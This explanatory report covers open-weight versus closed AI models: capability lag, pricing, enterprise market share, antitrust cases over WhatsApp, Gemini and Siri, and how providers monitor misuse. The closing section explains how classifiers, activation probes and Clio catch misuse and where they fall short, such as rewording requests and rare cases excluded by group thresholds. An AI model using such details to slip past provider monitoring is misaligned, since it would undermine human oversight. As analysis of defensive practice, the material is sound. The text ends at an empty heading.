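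Huang is right that outsiders can check an open-weight model more thoroughly, but the comparison with medicine is weaker on misuse. Unlike a published drug trial, which lets other scientists check a result, published weights also give everyone the working product. Amodei's point about hosting is less convincing now that Muse Glimmer fits on a personal computer and Meta has run even Muse Spark Open on two linked desktop machines.

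Nvidia gains when more organisations run their own models, because each needs chips. It also gains from closed models, whose developers are among its biggest customers, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. The two companies disagree more sharply over China. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants tight limits on chip exports, and in January 2026 he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants to sell chips to China, which is home to many of the developers who publish the strongest open-weight models.

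Anthropic sells access to closed models, and every good open-weight model gives Anthropic's customers a cheaper alternative. The company has lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, as Ars Technica notes. Such help could slow the spread of dangerous abilities and would also protect Anthropic's prices.

Zuckerberg has taken parts of both positions. In his August essay, he attacks the idea that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power", a criticism close to Huang's complaint about Anthropic. Two months later, Meta withheld the weights of Muse Wonder.

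## How far open-weight models trail, and what that does to prices and choice

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. People who want to run a model themselves must wait that long for one as good as the best closed model, and a closed developer can charge extra for being ahead only during that time. Most recent estimates put the lag between two and six months, and much of the spread comes from how people measure it.

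### Measuring the lag from release dates

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many models through the same tests and combines each model's results into one score. For each major open-weight model, Raschka calculated the lag at release, which is the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open-weight model's weights became public.

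Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on November 4. By December 3 this lag had grown to 93 days, because no one had published a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 175 days before Ergo's release on December 1, so by December 3 Ergo's lag was 177 days.

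The lag at release shows how quickly a developer caught up, while the lag today shows how old the best downloadable ability is and grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Because each model's lag is smallest on release day, a company planning to rely on open weights should expect to be further behind than release-day figures suggest. Neither figure predicts when an open-weight model will match the current closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

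Both figures are also too low as measures of how far the public is behind the leading labs. Raschka measures the gap from the date a closed model becomes publicly available. If a lab finishes a model in June, uses it internally and sells it from September, an open-weight model that matches it in November looks two months behind but is five months behind what the lab had. Developers of open-weight models may also have better models they haven't published, which matters for comparing the labs' skill but not for people who can use only what they can download.

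Raschka's results don't show the gap narrowing steadily. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind this July.

### Why other estimates differ

The research group Epoch AI estimated in May that open-weight models had lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it measured how long ago a closed model had first exceeded the capability of the best open-weight model available. Because the average covers every day, it includes the growth in the lag between open-weight releases.

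Epoch was also more lenient about what counts as catching up. Its scores are uncertain, so it re-estimated them many times from resampled test results, and it counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of these runs. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months. Raschka's rule is closer to this stricter version, so six months is the fairer number to compare with the 64 and 177 days.

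Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, which suggests that the lag has grown slightly. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that the lag shrank on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Open-weight models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model in early 2024 and 13 weeks in early 2025. The difference may come from using a single test. As scores approach the maximum, the best models have less room to improve, so weaker models catch up on that test even if they remain behind on others.

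Mozilla estimated that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks they can do. The evaluation organisation METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In Mozilla's fit to METR's data, this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, and it is 1.74 times as long for the best closed models as for the best open-weight ones. At that doubling rate, a 1.74-fold increase takes 4.4 months.

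The same calculation shows that the gap in task length can widen even if the lag in months stays the same. If closed models doubled their task length every three months, a lag of 4.4 months would mean they could do tasks 2.8 times as long as open-weight models could. In Mozilla's fit, open-weight models also double their task length faster than closed models do, every 3.9 months, and would overtake them in about eleven months if both trends continued. Epoch's figures suggest the opposite, so Mozilla's trend is a weak basis for a forecast.

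The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual test based on photos of furniture assembly, and six to seven months in cyber capability.

### What public tests miss

Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, probably because their developers tune them harder for public ones. Amazon (2026), in *Introducing Amazon Ergo*, reported results for several models on a public coding test, DeepSWE, and on private tasks from its own businesses, which it kept out of Ergo's training data.

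| Share of tasks completed | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, public | 77.9% | 74.2% | 71.3% | 75.2% |
| Amazon's private software tasks | 58.6% | 65.4% | 85.3% | 78.7% |
| Amazon's private very long tasks | 13.1% | 20.5% | 60.1% | 72.6% |

Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Opus 5.5 by almost 7 percentage points on the public test but trails it by 27 on the private software tasks. Amazon had a reason to choose tasks that suit Ergo. It had less reason to favor Kimi or Opus, since it built neither, although it does sell access to Anthropic's models. The private tasks may also be harder. Still, the results fit Epoch's warning and suggest that open-weight models' lag on long, unfamiliar work is longer than the public indexes show.

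*What comes next with open models*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, similarly argues that many of the most impressive gains in closed models don't show up on public tests. Distillation helps explain why the measured lag is so short, but it gets harder when a model's skill lies in long sequences of actions instead of single answers.

### How open weights push prices down

Only a closed model's developer and the hosts it chooses can sell the model. Nagle and Yue found five outlets for Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, all charging the same price, so Anthropic presumably set it. Sixteen hosting providers sold DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model. Customers could switch to a cheaper host and get the same model, which gives each host a reason to cut its price until it barely covers the cost of running the model.

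On December 3, two days after Amazon published Ergo's weights, ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed offers from seven companies. Prices ranged from $0.90 to $1.10 per million input tokens and from $2.70 to $3.30 per million output tokens. Five of the six companies other than Amazon charged Amazon's standard price of $1 for input and $3 for output.

Such similar prices don't prove that Ergo already sells at cost, because the rivals may have copied Amazon's prices. They may also have higher costs, since Amazon designs its own chips and Ergo's licence entitles it to a share of some hosts' revenue. The offers also differ. One host accepts conversations only a quarter as long as the others do, and several store the weights at low precision, which can make answers worse.

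Nagle and Yue found that in the summer of 2025, customers paid an average of $0.23 per million tokens for open-weight models, 87% less than the $1.86 they paid for closed ones. They attribute most of the difference to competition among hosts. Their data support this only weakly, because the number of hosts explains about 5% of the variation in price among open-weight models. Many open-weight models are also smaller, and so cheaper to run.

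Licences can limit this competition. Lambert lists MiniMax M3, Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open among the models whose larger hosts need a separate agreement. If that agreement includes a royalty, the price can fall only to the running cost plus the royalty. Open-weight prices can also rise. DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times on August 16, which Mozilla describes as the first list-price rise for an open model. DeepSeek's permissive licence lets customers move to another host, but no host can sell below its costs for long.

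Nagle and Yue think open weights probably also make closed models cheaper, but this is harder to show. Prices within each model family barely moved in the five months they studied. Closed developers can respond to open weights by adding a small, cheap model and keeping the price of their best one unchanged. Claude Fable 5.2 still costs eight times as much as Ergo per token sent and 13 times as much per token received.

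### What a buyer gets for the money

The discount on open-weight models varies widely. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, calculated in July that the median leading open-weight model was about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90% cheaper. In September, Mozilla reported that the best open-weight model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on an Artificial Analysis index, at 30% of the price.

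A price per token can mislead, because some models use far more tokens than others to do the same job. ZURB, a design company, reported in July that xAI's Grok needed about 14,000 tokens per task and Z.ai's GLM about 43,000. At three times GLM's price per token, Grok would therefore cost about the same per task.

Amazon reports that Ergo cost $1.41 per task on Amazon's private software tasks, against $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo cost a tenth as much as Claude Opus 5.5, which would put Opus at about $14 per task. Over 100 tasks, Opus would cost about $1,270 more and complete 20 more of them, or roughly $64 for each extra success. If an engineer needs an hour to find and fix a failed task, Opus is probably the better buy.

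If software can spot the failures automatically, a company could send all 100 tasks to Ergo for $141 and then send the 35 failures to Opus for about $490. The total of about $631 is less than half the price of using Opus for everything. Many companies seem to do something similar. In a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both.

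### Where the 88% figure comes from

The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) warns that three providers account for about 88% of AI API use among American enterprises. Its author, Hrant Kostanyan, works for Reflection, a startup that develops open-weight models. The figure comes from a report by the venture firm Menlo Ventures, *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), which put Anthropic's share at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%.

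In November 2025, Menlo asked 495 people who make decisions about AI at US companies what share of their AI work used each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the size of each company's applications and checked the totals against published financial results. The 88% is therefore an estimate of how American companies divided their spending a year ago, not a count of requests. It probably leaves out companies that run downloaded weights on their own machines, since they buy no API access.

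Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which came first in its survey. The venture firm a16z has invested in OpenAI, which came first in its own survey with about 56% of spending, twice Menlo's figure for OpenAI. The two firms surveyed different companies and may have counted different products, so neither ranking deserves much trust. But both surveys support the broader claim that a few closed developers received most of the money. Menlo put open-weight models at 11%, down from 19% a year earlier, and Chinese open-weight models at 1%.

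### Tokens have moved faster than money

Open-weight models' share of tokens has risen sharply on routing services, which let developers reach many models through one API. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that their share on Vercel's service rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. On OpenRouter, a larger service, Nagle and Yue found a share of about 21% in mid-2025, while Tunguz's more recent *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* reports 69%.

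Open-weight models appear to have a much smaller share of spending than of tokens. Fortune (2026) cites an analysis in which Anthropic handled about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but received roughly half of the money, which means its customers paid about seven times as much per token as everyone else. Token counts also overstate the use of open-weight models that need more tokens per task.

Routing services are a small and unusual part of the market. OpenRouter handled about 1% of it or less in 2025, by Nagle and Yue's estimates, and attracts developers who like to switch. Larger companies also seem to be shifting to open models, but the evidence is less precise. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, told Fortune in July that customers were moving towards cheaper open models. Amazon earns money from hosting those models, so he had a reason to encourage the move.

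Downloads are an even weaker measure of use. Ergo's weights had about 3,000 downloads on Hugging Face when ModelIndex.ai checked on December 3. Those could include a copy that a hosting provider uses to serve thousands of customers and a copy that a student never opens.

### Why cheaper models went unused

Nagle and Yue studied why customers kept choosing closed models that seemed to be worse value. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was used far more than Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B, even though Qwen beat it on two tests at about a tenth of the price. Using OpenRouter data from May to September 2025, they found that open-weight models were used 63% to 88% less than closed models with similar prices and test scores.

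They then simulated moving all of each closed model's use, week by week, to an open-weight model that scored higher and cost less, if one existed. Average prices fell by about 70% in the simulation. Across the whole market, the saving would have been $24.8 billion for 2025.

That number is better read as a measure of the puzzle than as money companies were wasting. It relies on the assumptions that test scores capture everything customers need and that OpenRouter resembles the rest of the market. Amazon's private tests suggest that the scores can overstate how good open-weight models are. Nagle works partly for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, but the paper openly acknowledges these limits and notes that some customers could have saved money by moving to newer closed models.

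The paper's possible reasons include the cost of adapting software to a new model, wanting an established supplier to hold responsible, and not noticing that a better model had come out. Some customers wrongly believed that a Chinese model running on American machines would send their data to China. The data can't separate these reasons. A mid-2025 Menlo survey supports the idea of inertia. Only 11% of teams had changed providers in a year, according to The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*.

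Running the models is another obstacle. In the Mozilla and SlashData survey, 27% of developers cited infrastructure costs as a challenge with open models and 23% cited difficulty deploying them, while 17% said the models weren't good enough. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach production.

The jump in OpenRouter's open-weight share since that study suggests that much of the resistance was temporary, at least among people who can switch easily. Better open-weight models and rising AI bills probably both helped.

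Nagle and Yue also estimated how much more customers would have paid without open-weight models if they had bought the cheapest equivalent closed model instead. The total was only $350 million to $1.23 billion for the whole market, because few people used open-weight models and cheap closed ones were available. The estimate leaves out any pressure that open-weight models put on closed-model prices, and it would presumably be higher at today's level of use.

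### Do open weights prevent a concentration of power?

Kostanyan argues that when a few companies supply nearly all AI, they can set prices and terms for everyone who depends on them, and an outage or policy change at one company affects all its customers. Open weights weaken this power because a customer who holds a copy can keep using it whatever the developer does. They also protect companies that can't run a large model themselves, as Ergo's seven sellers show.

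But having a copy of a model's weights gives no say over the next model. Training a leading model takes money and chips that few organisations have, and Nagle and Yue found that companies had developed every heavily used model in their data, open or closed. If those companies all stopped publishing weights tomorrow, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still work in a year. By then, however, closed models would have matched its ability for more than fifteen months, and the best would probably be much more capable.

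In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used Hugging Face data to estimate what developers gain from openness, and found that the short-term benefits cover less than half of the costs. Developers publish weights mainly because they expect a later reward, so they may stop if it doesn't come. Artzi adds in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if open-weight developers rely on distillation, closed labs are paying for much of the research behind the open models.

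Critics also point out that large companies profit from openness, as Amazon does when it rents out machines to run Ergo. Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, adds that Amazon can design its chips and models together so that Ergo runs especially well on its own cloud. But these profits don't give Amazon the control over Ergo that Anthropic has over Claude. Amazon can't charge much more than its rivals for Ergo, whereas Anthropic can charge what it likes for Claude until customers leave. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face in September, for nearly $13 billion, raises a greater concern about control, because one chip company now owns the site that most developers use to find and share models.

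The strongest objection may be that open weights replace dependence on a few American companies with dependence on a few Chinese ones. In August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were open-weight, and Chinese companies built seven of those. These companies can't take back what they have published, and a hosting provider outside China can run it without sending them any data. But they can change their licences, train political censorship into future models or keep the next one closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max. Artzi suspects that state support, and so state policy, shapes what they publish, although outsiders can't easily tell how much.

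American users now have domestic alternatives. Fried lists open-weight models from Amazon, Nvidia, Meta, Arcee AI and Reflection. By Raschka's measure, Ergo is 84 days behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, a tolerable gap for most work. These alternatives depend on American companies continuing to release open-weight models, and Ergo, the best of them, is only days old.

Open weights therefore protect customers better against high prices and sudden loss of access than against a few companies deciding what the next models will be like. They also mainly help companies and developers who choose their own models. People who use the assistant in a messaging app get the default model chosen by the app's owner, even if cheaper ones are available to download.

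## Competition for the assistant's place inside a platform

An app's owner chooses the default assistant and can decide whether users may reach any others there. In October 2025, Meta announced it would bar rival general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp. Authorities in Italy, Brazil, Türkiye and the EU have since ordered Meta to let them back in, but it still keeps them out almost everywhere else.

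### How an owner can favour its own model

The simplest method is default placement, which a company may pay for because many people use whichever assistant is already there. A Google executive testified in April 2025 that Google had been paying Samsung every month since January to preinstall the Gemini app on its phones.

An owner can also bundle an assistant with a product people already want, sometimes at a higher price. Microsoft added Copilot to its consumer Microsoft 365 subscriptions and raised the price. Australia's consumer regulator sued under consumer-protection law in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had told about 2.7 million subscribers to pay more or cancel, without mentioning a cheaper plan that left Copilot out. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds.

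A phone's operating system controls the microphone, the screen and what one app can do inside another. The company that owns the operating system can let its own assistant respond to a spoken wake phrase, read the screen and send messages through other apps, while giving rival assistants less access. This advantage grows as assistants move from answering questions to doing tasks, because a rival without access to the calendar can't move a meeting, however good its model is.

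The bluntest method is a rule that shuts rivals out, which Meta chose for WhatsApp.

### Tying, self-preferencing and interim measures

EU competition law allows a company to be dominant, which roughly means strong enough to ignore its competitors, but forbids it from abusing that position. One abuse is tying, which means making people who want one product take a second one with it. The European Commission, which enforces the law, found in 2004 that Microsoft had done this by supplying Windows only with its own media player included. Another abuse is self-preferencing, where a platform's owner favors its own product over rival products on the platform. The Commission fined Google for this in 2017 over its shopping service.

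A dominant company can also break the law by refusing rivals access. Courts used to require sharing only if rivals could not do without what they wanted to use, which is hard to prove. In February 2025, the EU's highest court relaxed that test in a case about Android Auto, Google's software for cars. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* applies the ruling to WhatsApp. If a company built a platform "with a view to enabling third-party undertakings to use it", refusing a rival can be illegal even if the rival could survive elsewhere.

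Investigations can take years, so an authority may order interim measures, which bind the company until the case ends. To order them, the Commission must find that the conduct looks illegal at first sight and that waiting risks serious and irreparable harm. The Commission rarely does so, because interim measures restrict a company that may turn out to have done nothing wrong. The WhatsApp order is only its second under the current rules, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

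### WhatsApp's rule against general-purpose chatbots

Companies use the WhatsApp Business API to connect their systems to the app, for example so that an airline can answer passengers. AI companies used it to offer assistants that people could message like any other contact. On October 15, 2025, Meta introduced terms that would ban "AI Providers" from using the API this way, starting January 15, 2026. The definition of "AI Providers", which the Italian Competition Authority quotes, covers developers of language models, general-purpose assistants and similar technologies, and lets Meta decide what counts as similar.

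The rule still allowed businesses to use AI for customer service, so a travel company could run a booking bot. According to PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly*, Meta said it had built the interface for customer support and business updates, and that general-purpose chatbots burdened its systems with extra messages and needed a different kind of support.

Meta's ban left its own assistant as the only one on WhatsApp. Chatbots may well have sent a lot of messages, and Meta earned nothing from their replies, which were free to send at the time. But a usage limit or a modest charge would have dealt with both problems, so neither explains why Meta needed a ban.

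Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, named ChatGPT, Perplexity, Luzia and Poke among the assistants that people had been able to use on WhatsApp (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT there, and Microsoft withdrew Copilot because of the rule.

### What the authorities have ordered

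Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) says the company allows rival assistants only where the law requires it. The table is based on the authorities' decisions and that page, which Meta last updated on October 15.

| Where | First order | Position of rival assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | December 2025 | Allowed; free since May 13 |
| Brazil | January 2026 | Allowed; Meta charges per message |
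| Türkiye | May 2026 | Allowed; free since October 15 |
| Rest of the EU, plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway | June 2026 | Allowed; free since May 13 |
| Everywhere else | None that Meta lists | Barred |

Italy acted first because it already had a case open. The Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025) explains that the authority had been investigating since July 2025 whether Meta abused its position by building Meta AI into WhatsApp and displaying it more prominently than competing services. The authority added the new terms to the case in November and ordered Meta to suspend them in December.

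The European Commission opened its own investigation in December. In March, Meta offered to readmit rivals for a fee, which the Commission considered so high that it amounted to the same ban. Meta stopped charging on May 13, eight days after an oral hearing, so the June 9 order mostly made binding what Meta was already doing. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta must keep the terms that applied before October 15, 2025, or it could be fined up to 10% of its yearly turnover. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest.

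Meta called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This complaint became stronger on October 1, when Meta resumed charging businesses in general for ordinary replies to users' messages. A European shop now pays to answer a customer, while OpenAI can answer a user for free.

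Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, and the Commission published its full decision on October 20. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* lists three arguments that the Commission rejected: that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified excluding them, and that the fee restored their meaningful access. The court could still disagree, and the Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

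### Brazil's dispute over the fee

WhatsApp is harder to avoid in Brazil than in most of Europe. PPC Land's *Brazil blocks Meta's WhatsApp AI chatbot ban in surprise move* (2026) cites a finding by CADE, Brazil's competition authority, that 99% of smartphone owners have it installed and 97% open it daily or almost daily. Luzia and Zapia, two companies that offer assistants through the app, complained to CADE in November 2025. On January 12, CADE suspended Meta's ban on outside AI chatbots. A federal court lifted the suspension, but CADE's tribunal unanimously restored it on March 4. According to CADE, Meta's companies argued that chatbots could overload WhatsApp's infrastructure, but the tribunal held that excluding every outside AI tool was disproportionate.

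Meta responded by charging for access. Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense upheld preliminary injunction suspending Meta's update* gives the fee as $0.0625 for each message a chatbot sends, the same as Meta's price for a marketing message. Ten replies a day would cost the assistant's maker almost $19 per user per month, about the price of a ChatGPT Plus subscription. A free assistant that earns a few dollars a year from each user could not cover that cost.

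In April, CADE ruled that the charge broke its order and upheld a fine of 250,000 reais a day. Meta had argued that the order forbade only exclusion and that the fee was commercially reasonable. In May, Meta told CADE that a court in São Paulo had suspended the fine and ordered talks between the two sides, according to MLex's *Meta says São Paulo court has suspended daily fine over WhatsApp, AI*.

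The fine may have been too small to matter. *Meta's chatbot revenue in Brazil tops CADE fine in WhatsApp API dispute* (Baumert, 2026) describes a report in which CADE warned that Meta might be earning enough from the fee to offset the fine. At about five reais to the dollar, 800,000 paid messages a day would cover the fine, and Brazil has more than 150 million WhatsApp users.

That warning also weakens the claim that the fee works as a ban, because Meta can earn this much only if some assistants are paying. They may be paying at a loss to keep their users while the case continues, but CADE would need their financial accounts to prove it.

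### What the Google search ruling means for Gemini

A US court has restricted how Google can pay to put Gemini on other companies' devices. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search, largely by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make its search engine the default. On September 2, 2025, he included the Gemini app in his remedies to stop Google from using the same method with a newer product, although nobody had shown that Google had a monopoly in AI assistants.

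Google is barred from signing exclusive contracts to distribute the Gemini app. It also cannot require phone makers to take Gemini in order to get the Play Store, Android's main app store, or stop partners from offering a rival assistant on the same device. Mehta added in December that any contract making Google's search engine or AI app the default must end after a year.

Mehta still lets Google pay for placement, and he refused to require a screen where users choose a search engine. The ban covers only deals with other companies, so Google can also keep putting Gemini into its own Search and Chrome. A rival can compete each year to be the default on a Samsung phone, but it may have to outbid Google, one of the richest companies in the world.

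An AI developer may have a more realistic chance of getting its assistant onto a phone alongside the default assistant than of replacing it. In February 2026, Samsung announced that its new Galaxy phones would also have Perplexity's assistant built in, with its own wake phrase. A contract that kept other assistants off the phone would have prevented this.

Mehta also ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. This could improve a rival assistant's answers about current events, but it wouldn't get the assistant installed on phones. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department, which had wanted stronger remedies, appealed in February.

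### Access to Android under the Digital Markets Act

Unlike the WhatsApp cases, the EU's Digital Markets Act relies on duties set in advance for the largest platforms, so the Commission doesn't have to prove an abuse each time. One duty is to give other companies free and effective access to the phone functions that the platform's own services use.

On January 27, 2026, the Commission opened proceedings to spell out what this means for Google, focusing on the Android features that Gemini uses. A second set of proceedings concerns search data, including whether chatbot makers are entitled to it. The Commission uses such proceedings to tell a company how to comply, not to accuse it of breaking the law. It gave itself six months to complete them.

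Google replied that Android is already open and that more rules, often prompted by competitors' complaints, could harm privacy and security. Google's security argument deserves more weight than Meta's did over WhatsApp. A chatbot on WhatsApp receives what people send it, but an assistant that can read the screen may also read a bank balance or a private message, and one that can operate apps could be tricked into sending money.

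Gemini creates the same dangers when it has the same access, so the argument better supports strict conditions for every assistant than reserving the functions for Gemini. Phones already require the user's permission before an app uses the camera, and they could require it before an assistant reads the screen. It is harder to decide who should check whether a small developer deserves such access, because Google has the expertise to do it but also a reason to delay.

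Companies can also respond to access rules by withholding features. In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back several new features in the EU, including its Apple Intelligence AI tools, and blamed the Digital Markets Act.

### Google's models inside Siri

Apple controls the iPhone but had fallen behind in building models. On January 12, 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's models on Gemini models and Google's cloud technology. The models would power features including a more personal Siri and run on Apple's devices and private servers. Neither company announced a price, but Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year.

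Apple pays Google for the technology behind Siri, whereas in the search deal Google pays Apple for the default position. Apple keeps the assistant's position for itself, and users see Siri. Mehta's limits on distributing the Gemini app may not apply, since Apple isn't distributing that app.

Model makers competed for this contract by persuading one company, and iPhone owners had no direct say. Owners can still install ChatGPT or Claude, but those apps don't have all the access Siri has. Google's technology now underlies the built-in assistants of both major phone systems, which is why Elon Musk, whose company makes a competing model, called the deal an unreasonable concentration of power. Unlike its users, Apple can switch suppliers, and it can do so without changing anything they see.

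### Does losing one platform shut a rival out?

In competition law, foreclosure means that a company's conduct keeps rivals from reaching enough customers to compete. Ribera argues that Meta is using WhatsApp's reach to foreclose rival assistants, and that a few companies could come to dominate the market before an ordinary investigation ends.

Platform owners reply that people like built-in assistants, which are convenient and often free. This is a good defence of the Meta AI button, but it doesn't do much to justify the ban, because Meta could have kept the button and let ChatGPT stay. None of the four authorities' interim orders requires Meta to remove its assistant. Convenience is far more relevant to Italy's original complaint about prominence, because a remedy there might make WhatsApp slightly less convenient for people who are happy with Meta AI.

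People can also use several assistants at once. A WhatsApp user who lost ChatGPT in January could install its app the same day. The ban was a minor problem for OpenAI. ChatGPT passed a billion users six months later, and its 50 million WhatsApp users would have made up only about 5% of that total even if none of them had used it elsewhere.

The rule was much worse for companies like Luzia and Zapia, which few people would look for in an app store. The two companies told CADE that it could close the Brazilian market for assistants in messaging apps. The foreclosure argument is convincing for companies of this kind, which the Commission says could challenge the large incumbents. They might not have done so even without the rule, since a small assistant can fail for many other reasons.

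The best evidence against foreclosure, where platforms shut out rival assistants, is that ChatGPT became popular without a phone operating system or social network behind it. But the big platforms had no comparable assistant in 2022, whereas a newcomer today has to compete with a good one on nearly every device.

Meta's policy differs by country, which may eventually provide better evidence of whether rival assistants need WhatsApp. They can use it for free in the EU and Türkiye, must pay in Brazil and can't use it in most other places. If small assistants grow faster where access is free, after allowing for differences between the countries, the authorities will have a stronger case. If they don't, Meta's claim that rivals never needed WhatsApp will be more plausible.

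### What open weights can change

Luzia or Zapia can build an assistant on a downloaded model without training one, but reaching users through a platform may cost more than running the model. If a reply requires the model to read 1,000 tokens and write 300, generating it costs about $0.002 at the standard price for Amazon's open-weight Ergo. Meta charges more than $0.06 to deliver that reply to a user in Brazil, over 30 times as much. Generating the reply with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $0.02, so switching to Ergo would save less than $0.02 per reply and leave Meta's fee unchanged.

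Open weights are more useful to companies that already have their own devices or apps. A phone maker or messaging app with no AI lab can build its own assistant on a downloaded model, or threaten to do so when it negotiates with Google. This spreads control among more platform owners, but it doesn't help developers those owners shut out. A downloadable model also may not be good enough for the richest buyers. Apple could have adapted one for Siri but chose to pay Google, saying that Google's technology was the most capable foundation for its own models.

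People can usually install what they like on a personal computer, so someone with a good enough machine can run an open-weight assistant without any platform owner's permission. But they have to find it and set it up themselves, which most WhatsApp users will never do.

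## What the provider of a closed model can observe in use

Every message to a hosted assistant passes through the provider's servers, while an open-weight assistant running on a personal computer leaves no record with the model's developer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring and account bans depend on the provider's control over access. No company can employ enough people to read a billion conversations, so software has to choose the few that staff look at.

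### From a log entry to a banned account

The provider's servers log each request and answer, along with the account, the time and the network address. If the model is working as an agent, carrying out a task with tools such as a web browser, the log can also include every action it takes.

Automatic classifiers then score the text. A classifier is usually a small model that has learned from examples of one kind of misuse and estimates how likely a conversation is to involve it. Some classifiers run while the main model is answering and can stop the answer. Others check the logs later, when they can score a whole conversation. Providers also use probes, which are classifiers that take as input the numbers the main model computes internally as it processes a request. A user can reword a request to look innocent but can't directly edit those numbers.

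Staff investigate some of what the classifiers flag. OpenAI (2025) said it looks at patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions", because a single request is often ambiguous. For example, a security teacher and a criminal hacker may both ask how to scan a network. Investigators can check what else the account has done, which other accounts share its payment card or network address, and what has appeared in public.

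In August 2026, OpenAI described an investigation that began with AI-written social media posts and led to a website full of copied academic work that also had a "sovereignty" index that flattered Russia. Outsiders could check part of this account. The site belonged to a supposed Israeli institute that listed as affiliates at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute.

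The provider can close the accounts it links to an operation, but the people behind them may come back. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (October 2025) described banning accounts from a Russian influence operation that the company had disrupted a year earlier.

Providers also pass information to police, other companies and victims. US law requires them to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but they decide for themselves when to report most other matters. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a Canadian user over conversations about violence but decided that the conversations didn't justify telling the police. In February 2026, the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

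The provider can use what it observes to change its filters or retrain the model. After studying 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic updated its classifiers and extended its probes to cover the riskiest behaviour it had seen.

### How Clio groups conversations

A classifier detects only the kinds of misuse it was trained to detect. In December 2024, Anthropic published Clio, a system for discovering patterns in conversations without staff reading them or listing the patterns in advance.

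Clio uses a language model to write a short summary of each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, with similar summaries getting similar numbers, and uses these to group the summaries. The language model then writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and another automated check looks for any remaining private details. Staff might see that thousands of people asked for help with a visa application, but not who they were.

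Anthropic reported that Clio had exposed a network of accounts using similar prompts to write spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, so a classifier that scored conversations one at a time would have had little to detect. Clio also showed that existing classifiers had sometimes mistakenly flagged Dungeons & Dragons players for discussing combat.

This method finds common patterns much better than rare ones. Its results leave out any group below a minimum size, which protects the privacy of a patient who mentions an illness but also excludes a single person planning a poisoning.

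Anthropic later adapted the idea to agents that operate a computer. Software summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, which can reveal a click farm whose individual clicks look ordinary. Anthropic has also used Clio to study how people use AI at work, and OpenAI automatically classified about a million ChatGPT conversations to study what people ask for.

### Why most alarms are false

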